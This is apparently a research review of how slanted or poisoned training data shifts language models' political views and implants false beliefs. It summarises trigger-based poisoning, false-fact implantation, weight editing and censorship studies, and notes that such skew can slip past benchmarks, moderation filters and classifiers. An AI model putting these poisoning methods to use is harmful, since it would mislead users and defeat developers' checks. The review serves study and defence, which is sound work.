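For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 31,848 short texts, about 6.8 million tokens, to create RightWingGPT. The model moved to the right on four political quizzes.

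| Stage | Study and model | Dose | What the study measured | Result | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Souly and colleagues, 600 million to 13 billion weights | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked at every size | Not tested |
| Pretraining | Zhang and colleagues, 604 million to 7 billion weights | 0.001% of tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | More than in clean models | Result is from after post-training |
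| Pretraining | Zhang and colleagues, same sizes | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for the planted side | Higher than in clean models | Result is from after post-training |
| Pretraining | Graf and colleagues, 65 million weights | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for one company | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| Pretraining | Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion weights | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for one company | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |
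| Continued pretraining | Waight and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | 6,400 news articles | How often the answer favours China's government more than the base model's does | Almost 80% (50% means no change) | Result is from after light post-training |
| Continued pretraining | Churina and colleagues, Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion weights | 50% of the added text | False answers to factual questions | 27–33% | Not tested |
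| Fine-tuning | Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | About 1,000 answers | Lean score on the economy, from −1 to +1 | +1.72 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning | *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, GPT-3.5 | 31,848 texts | Four political quizzes | Moved right | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning | Graham and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 200 answers | Lean on topics outside the training data, from 0 to 1 | −0.19 or +0.17 | Not tested |
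| Preference learning | Fu and colleagues, Qwen 1.5 14B | 3% of answer pairs | Mentions of a subject after a trigger | +82 points | Not tested |
| Preference learning | Hilel and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 1,000 of 3,000 ratings | Preference for false financial news | From 27% to 85% | Not tested |

Graf's two rows are directly comparable because the test and the training recipe were the same. Souly's row and Zhang's first row are roughly comparable because they concern the same kind of behaviour. Most other comparisons between rows would be misleading.

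These results are hard to compare, first because they use different units. Waight's 80% is a win rate, while Chen's 1.72 is a shift in a lean score. Graf compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so a shift of 19 points doesn't mean that the share of the model's written replies recommending Citroën would rise by 19 points.

The doses are also percentages of different things. Churina's 50% is half of a small extra batch about 52 facts, whereas Graf's 0.1% is a share of all the model's training data. Waight's dose came last in training, which probably exaggerated its effect. That study also used LoRA, which takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the result may not carry over to a full pretraining run.

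The baselines also differ. Graf and Zhang compared their models with clean controls, but Rozado's and Chen's shifts include any effect that fine-tuning has regardless of slant, which can be large. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning four open models on control tasks significantly changed their economic scores in 69% of cases on average. The figure was also 69% for the target tasks, whose content the researchers expected to matter.

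Slant still seems to matter, since Chen's left-leaning and right-leaning copies ended up far apart and Rozado's "depolarizing" version ended up closer to the centre. But working out how much of the 1.72 comes from the slant would require a neutral copy trained on the same amount of text.

The last column has the most gaps. These matter a great deal for the pretraining rows, because no developer releases a chatbot without post-training. A customer who fine-tunes a model can stop there, so the gaps matter less for the fine-tuning rows.

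### Are larger models easier to skew?

Early fine-tuning experiments suggested that larger models are more susceptible to skewed data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 skewed samples taught models to misjudge the tone of texts that contained a trigger phrase, and a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many such errors as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a second test from the 2023 work, which aimed to make models produce random or repetitive output. In that test, the two smaller models did about equally badly, and the largest, with 11 billion weights, was the least affected. The later paper concludes from its own experiments that larger models are more susceptible.

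Draganov and colleagues found a similar trend with preferences for public figures. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights on identical data for each of 30 figures. The largest model adopted the preference for more of the figures, but the strength varied unpredictably from one figure to the next. Other fine-tuning results don't fit the trend. The larger Llama 2 generally shifted less in Chen's tests, and Fu and colleagues found no consistent order by model size.

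Graf's pretraining experiment suggests the opposite once post-training is included. Among the models given about 270,000 planted tokens, the one with 65 million weights kept 5.5 of its 9.5 points of slant after post-training, while the one with 709 million kept only 1.5 of 11.1.

Both patterns may occur because larger models learn more from each example, whether skewed or clean, so the last stage of training has the greatest effect on them. The skewed data comes last in the fine-tuning experiments, while Graf's experiments end with the clean data. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by training models of several sizes on the same skewed and clean data in both orders.

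Results from commercial models hint at the opposite. In Waight's audit, each company's larger model had a wider gap between its Chinese and English answers about China, even after full post-training. But the companies don't publish the models' sizes or data, so something other than size could explain the difference.

A newer result concerns general damage rather than views. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

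damage = C × ε^a.

If the training objective varies smoothly with the dose near its optimum, the theory predicts an exponent *a* of 2, so a tenth of the dose would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed during training. The researchers attribute this to rare but informative examples. For real language models, however, that part of the theory depends on an assumption about the training process.

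Both C and *a* were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage at any dose. But ε is less than 1, so a higher *a* makes the damage shrink faster as the dose falls. Under the formula, larger models are therefore more sensitive at high doses and could be less sensitive at very low ones. Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher doses than studies of planted text do, so their results don't show what happens at a few parts per million.

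These pretraining experiments were all far smaller than the training of a current commercial model. Souly's largest run used 260 billion tokens, while SpaceXAI reports more than ten trillion for Grok 4.5, at least 38 times as many. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 250 of Souly's documents would make up about 0.000004%. The number of documents needed stayed constant over a twentyfold increase in training data, so the pattern is unlikely to fail suddenly just beyond that range, but nobody has published a test with forty times as much data as Souly's largest run or with full commercial post-training.

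There is even less evidence on political views, because the experiments that trained models from scratch used gibberish, product comparisons, simple facts or random corruption. A direct test would be to pretrain models of several sizes with different amounts of one-sided text about a well-covered subject, such as taxes, in their data, then give them all the same full post-training.

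## Whether the answers stay sensible

After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, several critics argued that nobody can push a capable model far from the evidence without ruining it. If they are right, there is a limit to how far developers can skew a model's training and still have a useful model. But the critics don't all have the same kind of failure in mind.

### Four tests of coherence

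Fluency is the easiest thing to check, because a tester can read a page of the model's output and see whether it is grammatical and stays on the subject. Scores on unrelated tasks are nearly as easy to check. A model that has learned to favour tax cuts should still solve equations and pass a biology exam about as well as a control model trained on unskewed data.

Agreement between answers takes more work. If a model says a tax cut doubled the government's revenue, its estimate of that year's deficit should reflect the extra money, and rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. Justification means the model can give relevant reasons for a position and respond to objections. A good lawyer can do this for either side, so being able to justify a position doesn't make it right.

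Developers routinely check fluency and general ability, but these checks can miss the effects of skewed data. Nearly all of Graham's slanted copies of GPT-4.1 kept their mathematics scores, although several had begun to give extreme answers. Testing agreement and justification requires questions about the skewed subject, and a developer who suspects nothing has no reason to write them.

### The argument that skew must break a model

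In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman describes asking Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Its AI summaries said that climate change is real and that tax cuts rarely, if ever, fully pay for themselves. Krugman says these answers match expert opinion and contradict current Republican views. He argues that the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories, and that nobody seems able to make an AI "MAGA-friendly without also making it vile and insane".

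Developers train models to be kind, helpful and truthful. Ryan Cooper, a journalist at *The American Prospect*, argues that these traits are associated with "woke" answers, so training against those answers reverses all of them at once and brings in cruelty and Nazism. He cites the research on emergent misalignment. Experts told him that adjusting every weight in post-training would degrade or break a model.

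He allows that someone could train a new model on "conservatism minus the Nazis", but expects it to be expensive and weaker than its rivals because it would have less text to learn from. That objection may not apply to Musk's plan, since rewriting a corpus doesn't have to make it smaller.

Musk shares the premise that falsehoods harm a model, but he and his critics disagree about which text is false. In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, Marcus quotes Musk as saying that rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI.

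The MechaHitler episode is poor evidence for either version of the argument. xAI blamed Grok's instructions and said that experiments had identified the lines responsible (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If that is right, the episode doesn't show what slanted training would do. Grok 4 came out the day after the antisemitic posts, and CBS News reported that it did better than competitors on independent "intelligence" tests, so whatever xAI had done to Grok's politics by then hadn't ruined the model's general ability.

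Grok has also stayed fairly accurate on science. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* finds it surprisingly consistent on climate change, vaccines and evolution, despite its developers' attempts to steer it. Hvylya's *Musk Tried to Build an Anti-Woke AI. Grok Still Sided with Fact-Checkers* summarises an essay by Dan Williams, who notes that Grok labels Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. Williams concludes that it is hard to push a capable model to ideological extremes without obviously breaking it. In the Swedish test, however, Grok differed from most other models on migration, crime and gender. This difference, alongside its ordinary answers on vaccines, is what one would expect if a model's values can shift without its factual answers changing.

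### What a slant has to disturb

The argument from facts has a simple core. Suppose that training changes the probability a model gives to claim A, and that the model's sense of how claim B depends on A stays the same. Then

change in P(B) = change in P(A) × [P(B if A) − P(B if not A)].

B has to move with A if the bracket is large, but A can move alone if it is close to zero. The natural reply to Krugman is that it is close to zero for many contested values, because you can infer almost nothing about how much money a government collected last year from whether it *should* cut taxes.

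Whether the answers stay sensible depends a lot on the kind of skew. Suppose a government collects 100 billion euros and spends 110 billion, so its deficit is 10 billion. It then cuts taxes, and the next year it collects 90 billion, still spends 110 billion and runs a deficit of 20 billion.

Training a model on a slanted opinion, such as that the tax cut was right, needn't change any of these figures. The model can still give the deficit as 20 billion and add that lower taxes were worth it. But the opinion is harder to reconcile with some other opinions, because the deficit equals spending minus revenue. If the model's answers also support higher spending and a smaller deficit, it would need to explain where the money comes from. A tester would notice this only by asking about taxes, spending and the deficit.

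A slanted selection of true facts distorts the model's generalisations. Suppose revenue fell after eight of ten similar tax cuts and rose after two, and a developer keeps only the articles about those two. Every remaining sentence is true, but revenue now rises after 100% of the tax cuts in the corpus instead of 20%. The model may forecast that the next tax cut will pay for itself. Nothing in its training text contradicts this, so its answers can be consistent with each other and still mislead. A tester needs to know about the eight missing cases to find the problem.

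Chatbots' answers already contain omissions of this sort. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They distinguished hard censorship, such as refusals, from soft censorship, in which the model leaves out or plays down key facts. They found some censorship in models from all regions, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. A model seldom showed both forms together.

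Training on a plain falsehood disturbs the model's other answers the most. Suppose the training text says that government revenue doubled to 200 billion. If spending was 110 billion, the government should have had a surplus of 90 billion. Let A be the claim that revenue doubled and B the claim that there was a surplus, with P(B if A) = 0.95 and P(B if not A) = 0.10. If training raises P(A) from 0.02 to 0.90, P(B) should rise by 0.88 × 0.85, or about 75 percentage points. Claims about borrowing, interest payments and that year's budget debate should change too.

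Training doesn't enforce the formula, however. It raises the probability of the sentences in the training text, and it changes other sentences only as far as the network connects them to those. The model may therefore say that revenue doubled and, two questions later, that the deficit grew to 20 billion. Or training may change related claims too, until the false claims agree with each other. The model doesn't have to become less fluent or worse at algebra in either case.

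### Values that move alone

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how far political answers can move while a model becomes more useful. It compares pretrained and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from two large American election surveys. The pretrained versions were near the political centre, except that Llama was between weak and strong Democrats in one survey. The post-trained versions were all close to strong Democrats. Krugman could answer that this shift moved the answers towards the evidence, so a shift to the right is the harder test.

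*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) produced such a shift without any training, so the models' weights, and whatever facts they store, stayed the same. Six models leaned left on three questionnaires when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. When the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican, their answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a left-wing asker.

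The paper interprets the default lean partly as accommodation to the sort of person who usually runs such tests. As evidence, it notes that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and those that started further left had more room to move. The shift itself still shows that a model can give right-leaning answers without retraining. It also shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, since its position depends on who asks.

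### False facts that hold up

If facts support each other, someone who wants to plant a false one can also plant others that support it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this for 24 false facts. For each one, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model turned those paragraphs into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually one false fact at a time.

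They sorted the false facts by how plausible the model would find them beforehand:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
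| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers did much more than ask for the fact. After training a copy to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

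Except for the blatant errors, the trained copies mostly kept the false beliefs and used them in tasks and estimates. In debate they often tried to convince Claude it was wrong, citing details from the invented background. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice and still settled on 450°F. It seldom reversed a conclusion it had stated early on, whether true or false.

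The model held the same false facts much less firmly when the researchers put them in the system prompt. It used them in tasks but often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts from a prompt, which worked better than a plain prompt, but those models still dropped the facts after repeated objections. A slant from training may therefore survive questioning that would expose an instruction.

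Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. In the strictest test, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers recognised most of the planted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so they could not distinguish some plausible falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

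These results are strong evidence that a model can learn a false fact without breaking. They also matter for Musk's plan, because a rewritten corpus could change a claim and its supporting claims together. However, Slocum and colleagues planted isolated facts and left value judgements and large systems of connected claims for later work.

The models that Churina and colleagues trained on false answers to 52 simple questions also changed their answers without becoming vague. The share of answers that matched neither the true nor the false option stayed between about 25% and 35% at every dose, while correct answers gave way to false ones. Early in training, the models could defend the false answers. A copy of the largest one gave helium the atomic number 4 and explained that its nucleus contains four protons. (It contains two, but counting protons is the right method.)

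In one experiment, false training seems to have changed how the model used some facts more than it erased them. A language model processes each prompt through a series of layers. In one copy, activity in the first two thirds of the layers still favoured "cheetah" over the false answer, "tiger", for the fastest animal, but the preference reversed near the end. Replacing the activity in late layers with that of a clean copy restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases.

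### What exam scores miss

In a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues described planting AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training corpus. According to a summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers, but the most popular public benchmarks did not detect the corrupted models.

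A model can learn false claims from its training data with little or no change in its average exam score. If an exam has 1,000 questions and the false claims make the model get five more of them wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. If the claims concern treatments that aren't on the exam, the score doesn't fall at all.

The researchers address this by checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. A program can extract a claim from an answer, such as that a drug treats a disease, and look for that link in the graph. This works whatever the model was trained on. It has no obvious counterpart for taxes, because a graph can store the size of last year's deficit but not whether the deficit was worth it.

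*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar pattern in a model whose weights were edited directly, without any training data. The researchers changed 1.1% of the weights to insert false biomedical facts, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the false facts but still performed as well on other biomedical tasks.

Churina's models did worse, with scores falling sharply on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The scores of a control given the same kind of extra training on true statements fell much less, so the falsehoods probably caused part of the decline. This is the best evidence here that training on false facts harms unrelated abilities.

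The other scores are harder to explain. Six of eight comparisons on truthfulness and alignment benchmarks showed no significant change, and the largest model became much better at formal logic, even when only 10% of the added text was false. Teaching a model false claims, such as that hockey players hit a ball, shouldn't improve its logic. Perhaps the training changed how the model formats or chooses its answers, which could also explain some of the fall on HellaSwag.

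Differences in dose may also explain why Churina's results differ from Alber's and Slocum's. All of Churina's added text was about the same 52 facts, with no ordinary text to maintain the model's other abilities. Alber's misinformation was a tiny part of a large corpus, and half of Slocum's documents were ordinary web pages.

### Does training for truth push a model left?

If Krugman is correct that reality contradicts right-wing views, training a model only to prefer true statements should move it to the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used Pythia models of three sizes to build reward models, which score answers in preference learning, and trained them to score true statements above false ones. The four training datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, school science,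 questions that tend to draw false answers, and simple facts written by other models.

The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. Openly political material can't explain this, because it made up only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found.

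The direction of the lean varied by topic, though. Adding the average lean to each topic's own effect gives −0.23 for labour unions, +0.03 for taxes and +0.15 for the death penalty, where negative numbers favour the left. Training for truth favoured right-leaning statements on taxes, one of Krugman's two examples. No fact settles whether a state should execute murderers, so a preference on that question can't come from checking it against reality.

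The reward models may have learned something that tends to accompany truth, such as a writing style, rather than truth itself. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of three words. This model showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets, which points to style in the machine-written dataset only. The researchers leave the cause open, and they acknowledge that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, could have introduced biases of its own.

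Later work offers other explanations. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual post-training goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless contain moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. As its title suggests, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) looks for the source in the pretrained models that developers build reward models on. Capital Gains' *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right* points to selection effects.

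On any of these accounts, a model can lean left without the left being correct about the facts. Even if being accurate did move models left on average, Krugman's conclusion would not follow. A developer could still move a model to the right on the death penalty or the proper size of the state without changing any of its factual claims. The developer would have to teach falsehoods only if it wanted the model to deny climate change or say that tax cuts always pay for themselves.

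### Chinese models as a natural experiment

Chinese developers have built capable models that give state-aligned answers, so a slanted model can evidently still be capable. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused much more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, and Western models 0% to 3%. The gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain them.

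But these models are poor evidence about the effects of skewed training data, because their developers have other ways to produce such answers and a legal reason to use them. CEIAS reports that an AI service must register with China's internet regulator before its public launch, and that 611 services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes restrictions applied in training and by filters on the online service. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 picked up some of its censorship.

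*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 to imitate the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but not to politically sensitive ones about China. The same procedure produced no such gap in Meta's Llama 2. These results are consistent with a slant that entered during post-training, although the paper does not claim that anyone put it there deliberately.

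In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models often made false claims about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answered correctly. They chose the questions that Qwen answered least accurately, so their results don't show how often it makes false claims in general. The models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. A model that had seen only the state's version in pretraining would have had no correct version to give. The researchers also noticed that a Llama model trained on R1's answers produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself.

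The Chinese models mainly show what happens when post-training suppresses answers the models learned in pretraining. They write fluently, and Casademunt and colleagues count R1 and the largest Qwen3.5 among the frontier open models. But the models' answers aren't always consistent. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's written reasoning and final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or calls to collective action.

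Contradictions can also occur within a single subject. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that an eight-billion-weight model gives to true and false statements. The model gave the statement that the government sent troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989 a log-probability 17.96 higher than false alternatives. But it gave the statement that China censors discussion of the massacre a log-probability 17.56 lower than false claims, such as that Chinese schools discuss it openly. Differences in length and wording affect these gaps, but hardly enough to reverse ones this large.

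Zuckerman suggests in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that American models are better evidence about corpora than Chinese ones, which might be expected to favour the Chinese government because someone ordered them to. He writes that Claude and ChatGPT also favour it when people ask in Chinese. The slant that Waight and colleagues measured in those models was weaker than DeepSeek's in the later repeat of their tests. The American models' slant did no obvious damage to their other abilities, and it went largely unnoticed until researchers asked the same questions in two languages.

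### Where coherence fails

Krugman and Cooper had extreme answers in mind as the failure. A model can give such answers while staying fluent and generally capable, as Graham's copies of GPT-4.1 did. This fits Cooper's idea that traits occur together, but training on balanced textbook answers also made that model more extreme, so a political slant was only part of the cause.

Beyond about 1,000 training steps, Churina's models still gave the false answers but could no longer defend them. One said Marseille was the capital of France, and when the researchers asked why, it wrote that it was planning a long weekend there and wanted advice on neighbourhoods. Another repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times.

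Churina and colleagues think the training overwrote the models' habits as assistants. The travel plans fit this explanation, since much of the added text imitated forum and social media posts. Thousands of training steps on 52 facts might do the same damage even if every fact were true. One could test this by training the control model for just as long and then asking it to explain its correct answers.

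The argument from facts predicts contradictions under questioning better than any other failure, and Slocum and colleagues found them where it predicts, among the blatant errors. After training on an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a passage that stated the same law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as the mistake.

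## Detecting skew in the training data

Developers can look for a slant in the training data before training, which takes less work than finding it in a finished model. They usually check samples one at a time and throw out the bad ones. This can catch insults, spam and plain falsehoods, but the choice of samples can also slant the data, even when every sample is true and polite.

### A lopsided set of acceptable articles

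Suppose a training set has 200 articles about tax cuts, all accurate and civil, of which 130 argue for the cuts and 70 against. A moderator and a fact-checker would pass every one, so someone has to count the articles on each side to find the imbalance. If the developer drew the articles at random from a pool split evenly between the two sides, about 100 would favour the cuts, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The actual number is 4.2 standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 draws.

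The same approach works for tone. Give each article a lean score from −1 to +1 and compare the set's average with that of a reference set:

t = (mean of set − mean of reference) / √(s²/n + s_ref²/n_ref),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of articles. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 while individual articles typically vary by 0.5. No single article would stand out, but with 1,000 articles in each set, t is about 4.5, far more than chance would explain.

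The test needs a reference share, and statistics alone can't determine which share is fair. If 65% of the original pool favoured tax cuts, then a fair draw should give 130 out of 200. The test is also unreliable for small doses. In the earlier toy corpus, adding 250 skewed documents to 10,000 evenly split ones raised the favoured share to 51.2%, about 2.5 standard deviations above half. A developer who tested 1,000 clean topics would see a gap that large in more than a dozen of them by chance.

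### Keyword filters and judge models

Keyword filters need little compute, so they can scan a whole corpus, but someone has to know which words to list. Moderation filters screen for things like threats and hate speech, so they don't flag a courteous essay about the best tax base. Graham's slanted economics answers passed OpenAI's moderation screening for this reason.

Even a good keyword filter may not stop a behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that Dolci, an open preference dataset, rewarded fan fiction on questionable themes. They removed those examples with keyword patterns and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, but preference learning still tended to strengthen the behaviour. They then found a much larger group of such stories in the example answers from the previous training stage. They suspect that the remaining preference pairs rewarded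 fan fiction in general, and that this strengthened the questionable kind too.

A language model acting as a judge can read for meaning and read many samples together. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers can predict an unexpected effect of a dataset from its contents. Machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same 64 datasets, although larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

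So a judge model is worth using, and human review alone is a poor safeguard. But a test in which guessing succeeds half the time has only a few possible answers, and a developer screening real data has no such shortlist. A judge would also raise many false alarms if few datasets were skewed. Suppose 10 datasets in 1,000 are skewed and a judge classifies 86% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 9 of the skewed datasets and 139 of the others, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct.

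### The political content of six open corpora

A classifier can measure the political skew of a whole corpus by sorting its documents by political lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt. They chose three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data doesn't overlap. For OLMo 3, they also had the midtraining and post-training data.

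They drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from the larger corpora, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covered non-political text and political text with no clear lean.

| Corpus | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
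| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci, example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci, preference pairs | OLMo 3, preference learning | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. The post-training data had less political content but was much more lopsided. Its left-leaning share isn't negligible, since Chen's partisan answers made up about 2% of the mixture that shifted Llama 2. Unlike these documents, though, Chen's answers were written to be partisan.

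The accuracy of these percentages depends on the classifier. On 2,923 news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Dolma that clearly leaned left or right, the rates were closer, at 89% and 81%. If the classifier missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents, the true imbalance would be larger than the table shows.

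Errors on neutral documents could matter more, because most documents are neutral. The classifier gave 14% of neutral news articles a political label. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But if it mislabelled 1% of the neutral pages, those errors would make up about a sixth of the pages it labelled political.

Ceron and colleagues therefore checked their result against the political leanings of news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and 1.34% of RefinedWeb, compared with 0.20% and 0.22% for right-leaning outlets. But their list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so the left would lead by nearly four to one even if every outlet supplied the same amount of text. They also describe limiting the check to documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, which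 would make the check partly dependent on the classifier.

Next they compared the data with the models' stated positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. Another language model labelled each document as supporting or opposing a policy, which gives the corpus a score:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

With 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against, the score would be 0.5. The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They phrased each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, for 2,160 answers per statement.

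The data and the models' answers were strongly correlated, at 0.88 on average. The correlation was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo 3 after training on example answers. For Pythia it was 0.66, which could be chance because many of its answers were unusable. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training, which suggests that post-training mostly strengthened a lean from the earlier training text rather than creating one.

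These correlations are weaker evidence of causation than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the four corpora used before post-training have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. So Falcon's answers would probably match Dolma almost as well as RefinedWeb, though Falcon never trained on Dolma. A stronger test would check whether each model matches its own corpus better than it matches the other corpora on the issues where they differ. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they measured an association, and that changing the data might not change the answers proportionally.

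A left-to-right ratio of 1.8 might just be the ratio on the English-language web, so it doesn't show that anyone skewed the corpus. It would be useful as a baseline, because a developer whose next corpus had a ratio of 0.5 would need to explain the change.

### Where the text came from and how it changed

Records of where each document came from can help developers find a slant they would miss by reading the text. If the records list each document's web address, date and supplier, a developer can check whether one supplier's documents lean differently from the rest, or train a control model without them. For text written by a model, the record should also name the model.

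Many datasets don't even include each document's web address, so Ceron and colleagues had to leave the Pile and both Dolci sets out of their outlet check. Complete addresses wouldn't be enough to detect skew, since most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was on sites that didn't belong to the state. Even when the sources are honest, a record of them doesn't show which of their articles someone left out.

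Some changes can be seen only by comparing two versions of a page. Wikipedia keeps every past version, so anyone can extract what a group of editors added, even if each addition is accurate. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) did this in *Small edits, large models*, tracing 125 edits on 115 pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about supermarkets, restaurants and politicians. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules, but together they draw attention to one subject, so they are a clear case of skew by selection.

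To see whether a model would learn from these edits, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They estimated how much each passage had helped the model predict text about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages were all edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance. A model fine-tuned on the edits alone also predicted animal-welfare text better than the original model did, with a perplexity of 8.4 compared with 11.9.

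Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its topics. Their experiment supports something narrower. The edits made up half of the training text, whereas in a real corpus they would be a vanishing fraction. The unrelated passages weren't about animals, so any text on animal welfare might have done as well. The older versions of the same pages would have been a better control for the effect of the editing. The researchers measured how well the model predicts text, which they acknowledge is different from what a chatbot says. (Two of the three work with groups that advocate for animals, and the paper recommends Wikipedia editing to such groups.)

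Comparing versions would work well for Musk's plan, because each corrected page has an original. A single correction might look reasonable, but the average change over a million pages could show that the corrections lean in one direction. Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in much the same way. The method requires both versions, so outsiders could not use it if the company kept the rewritten corpus private.

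### Tracing an answer back to the training text

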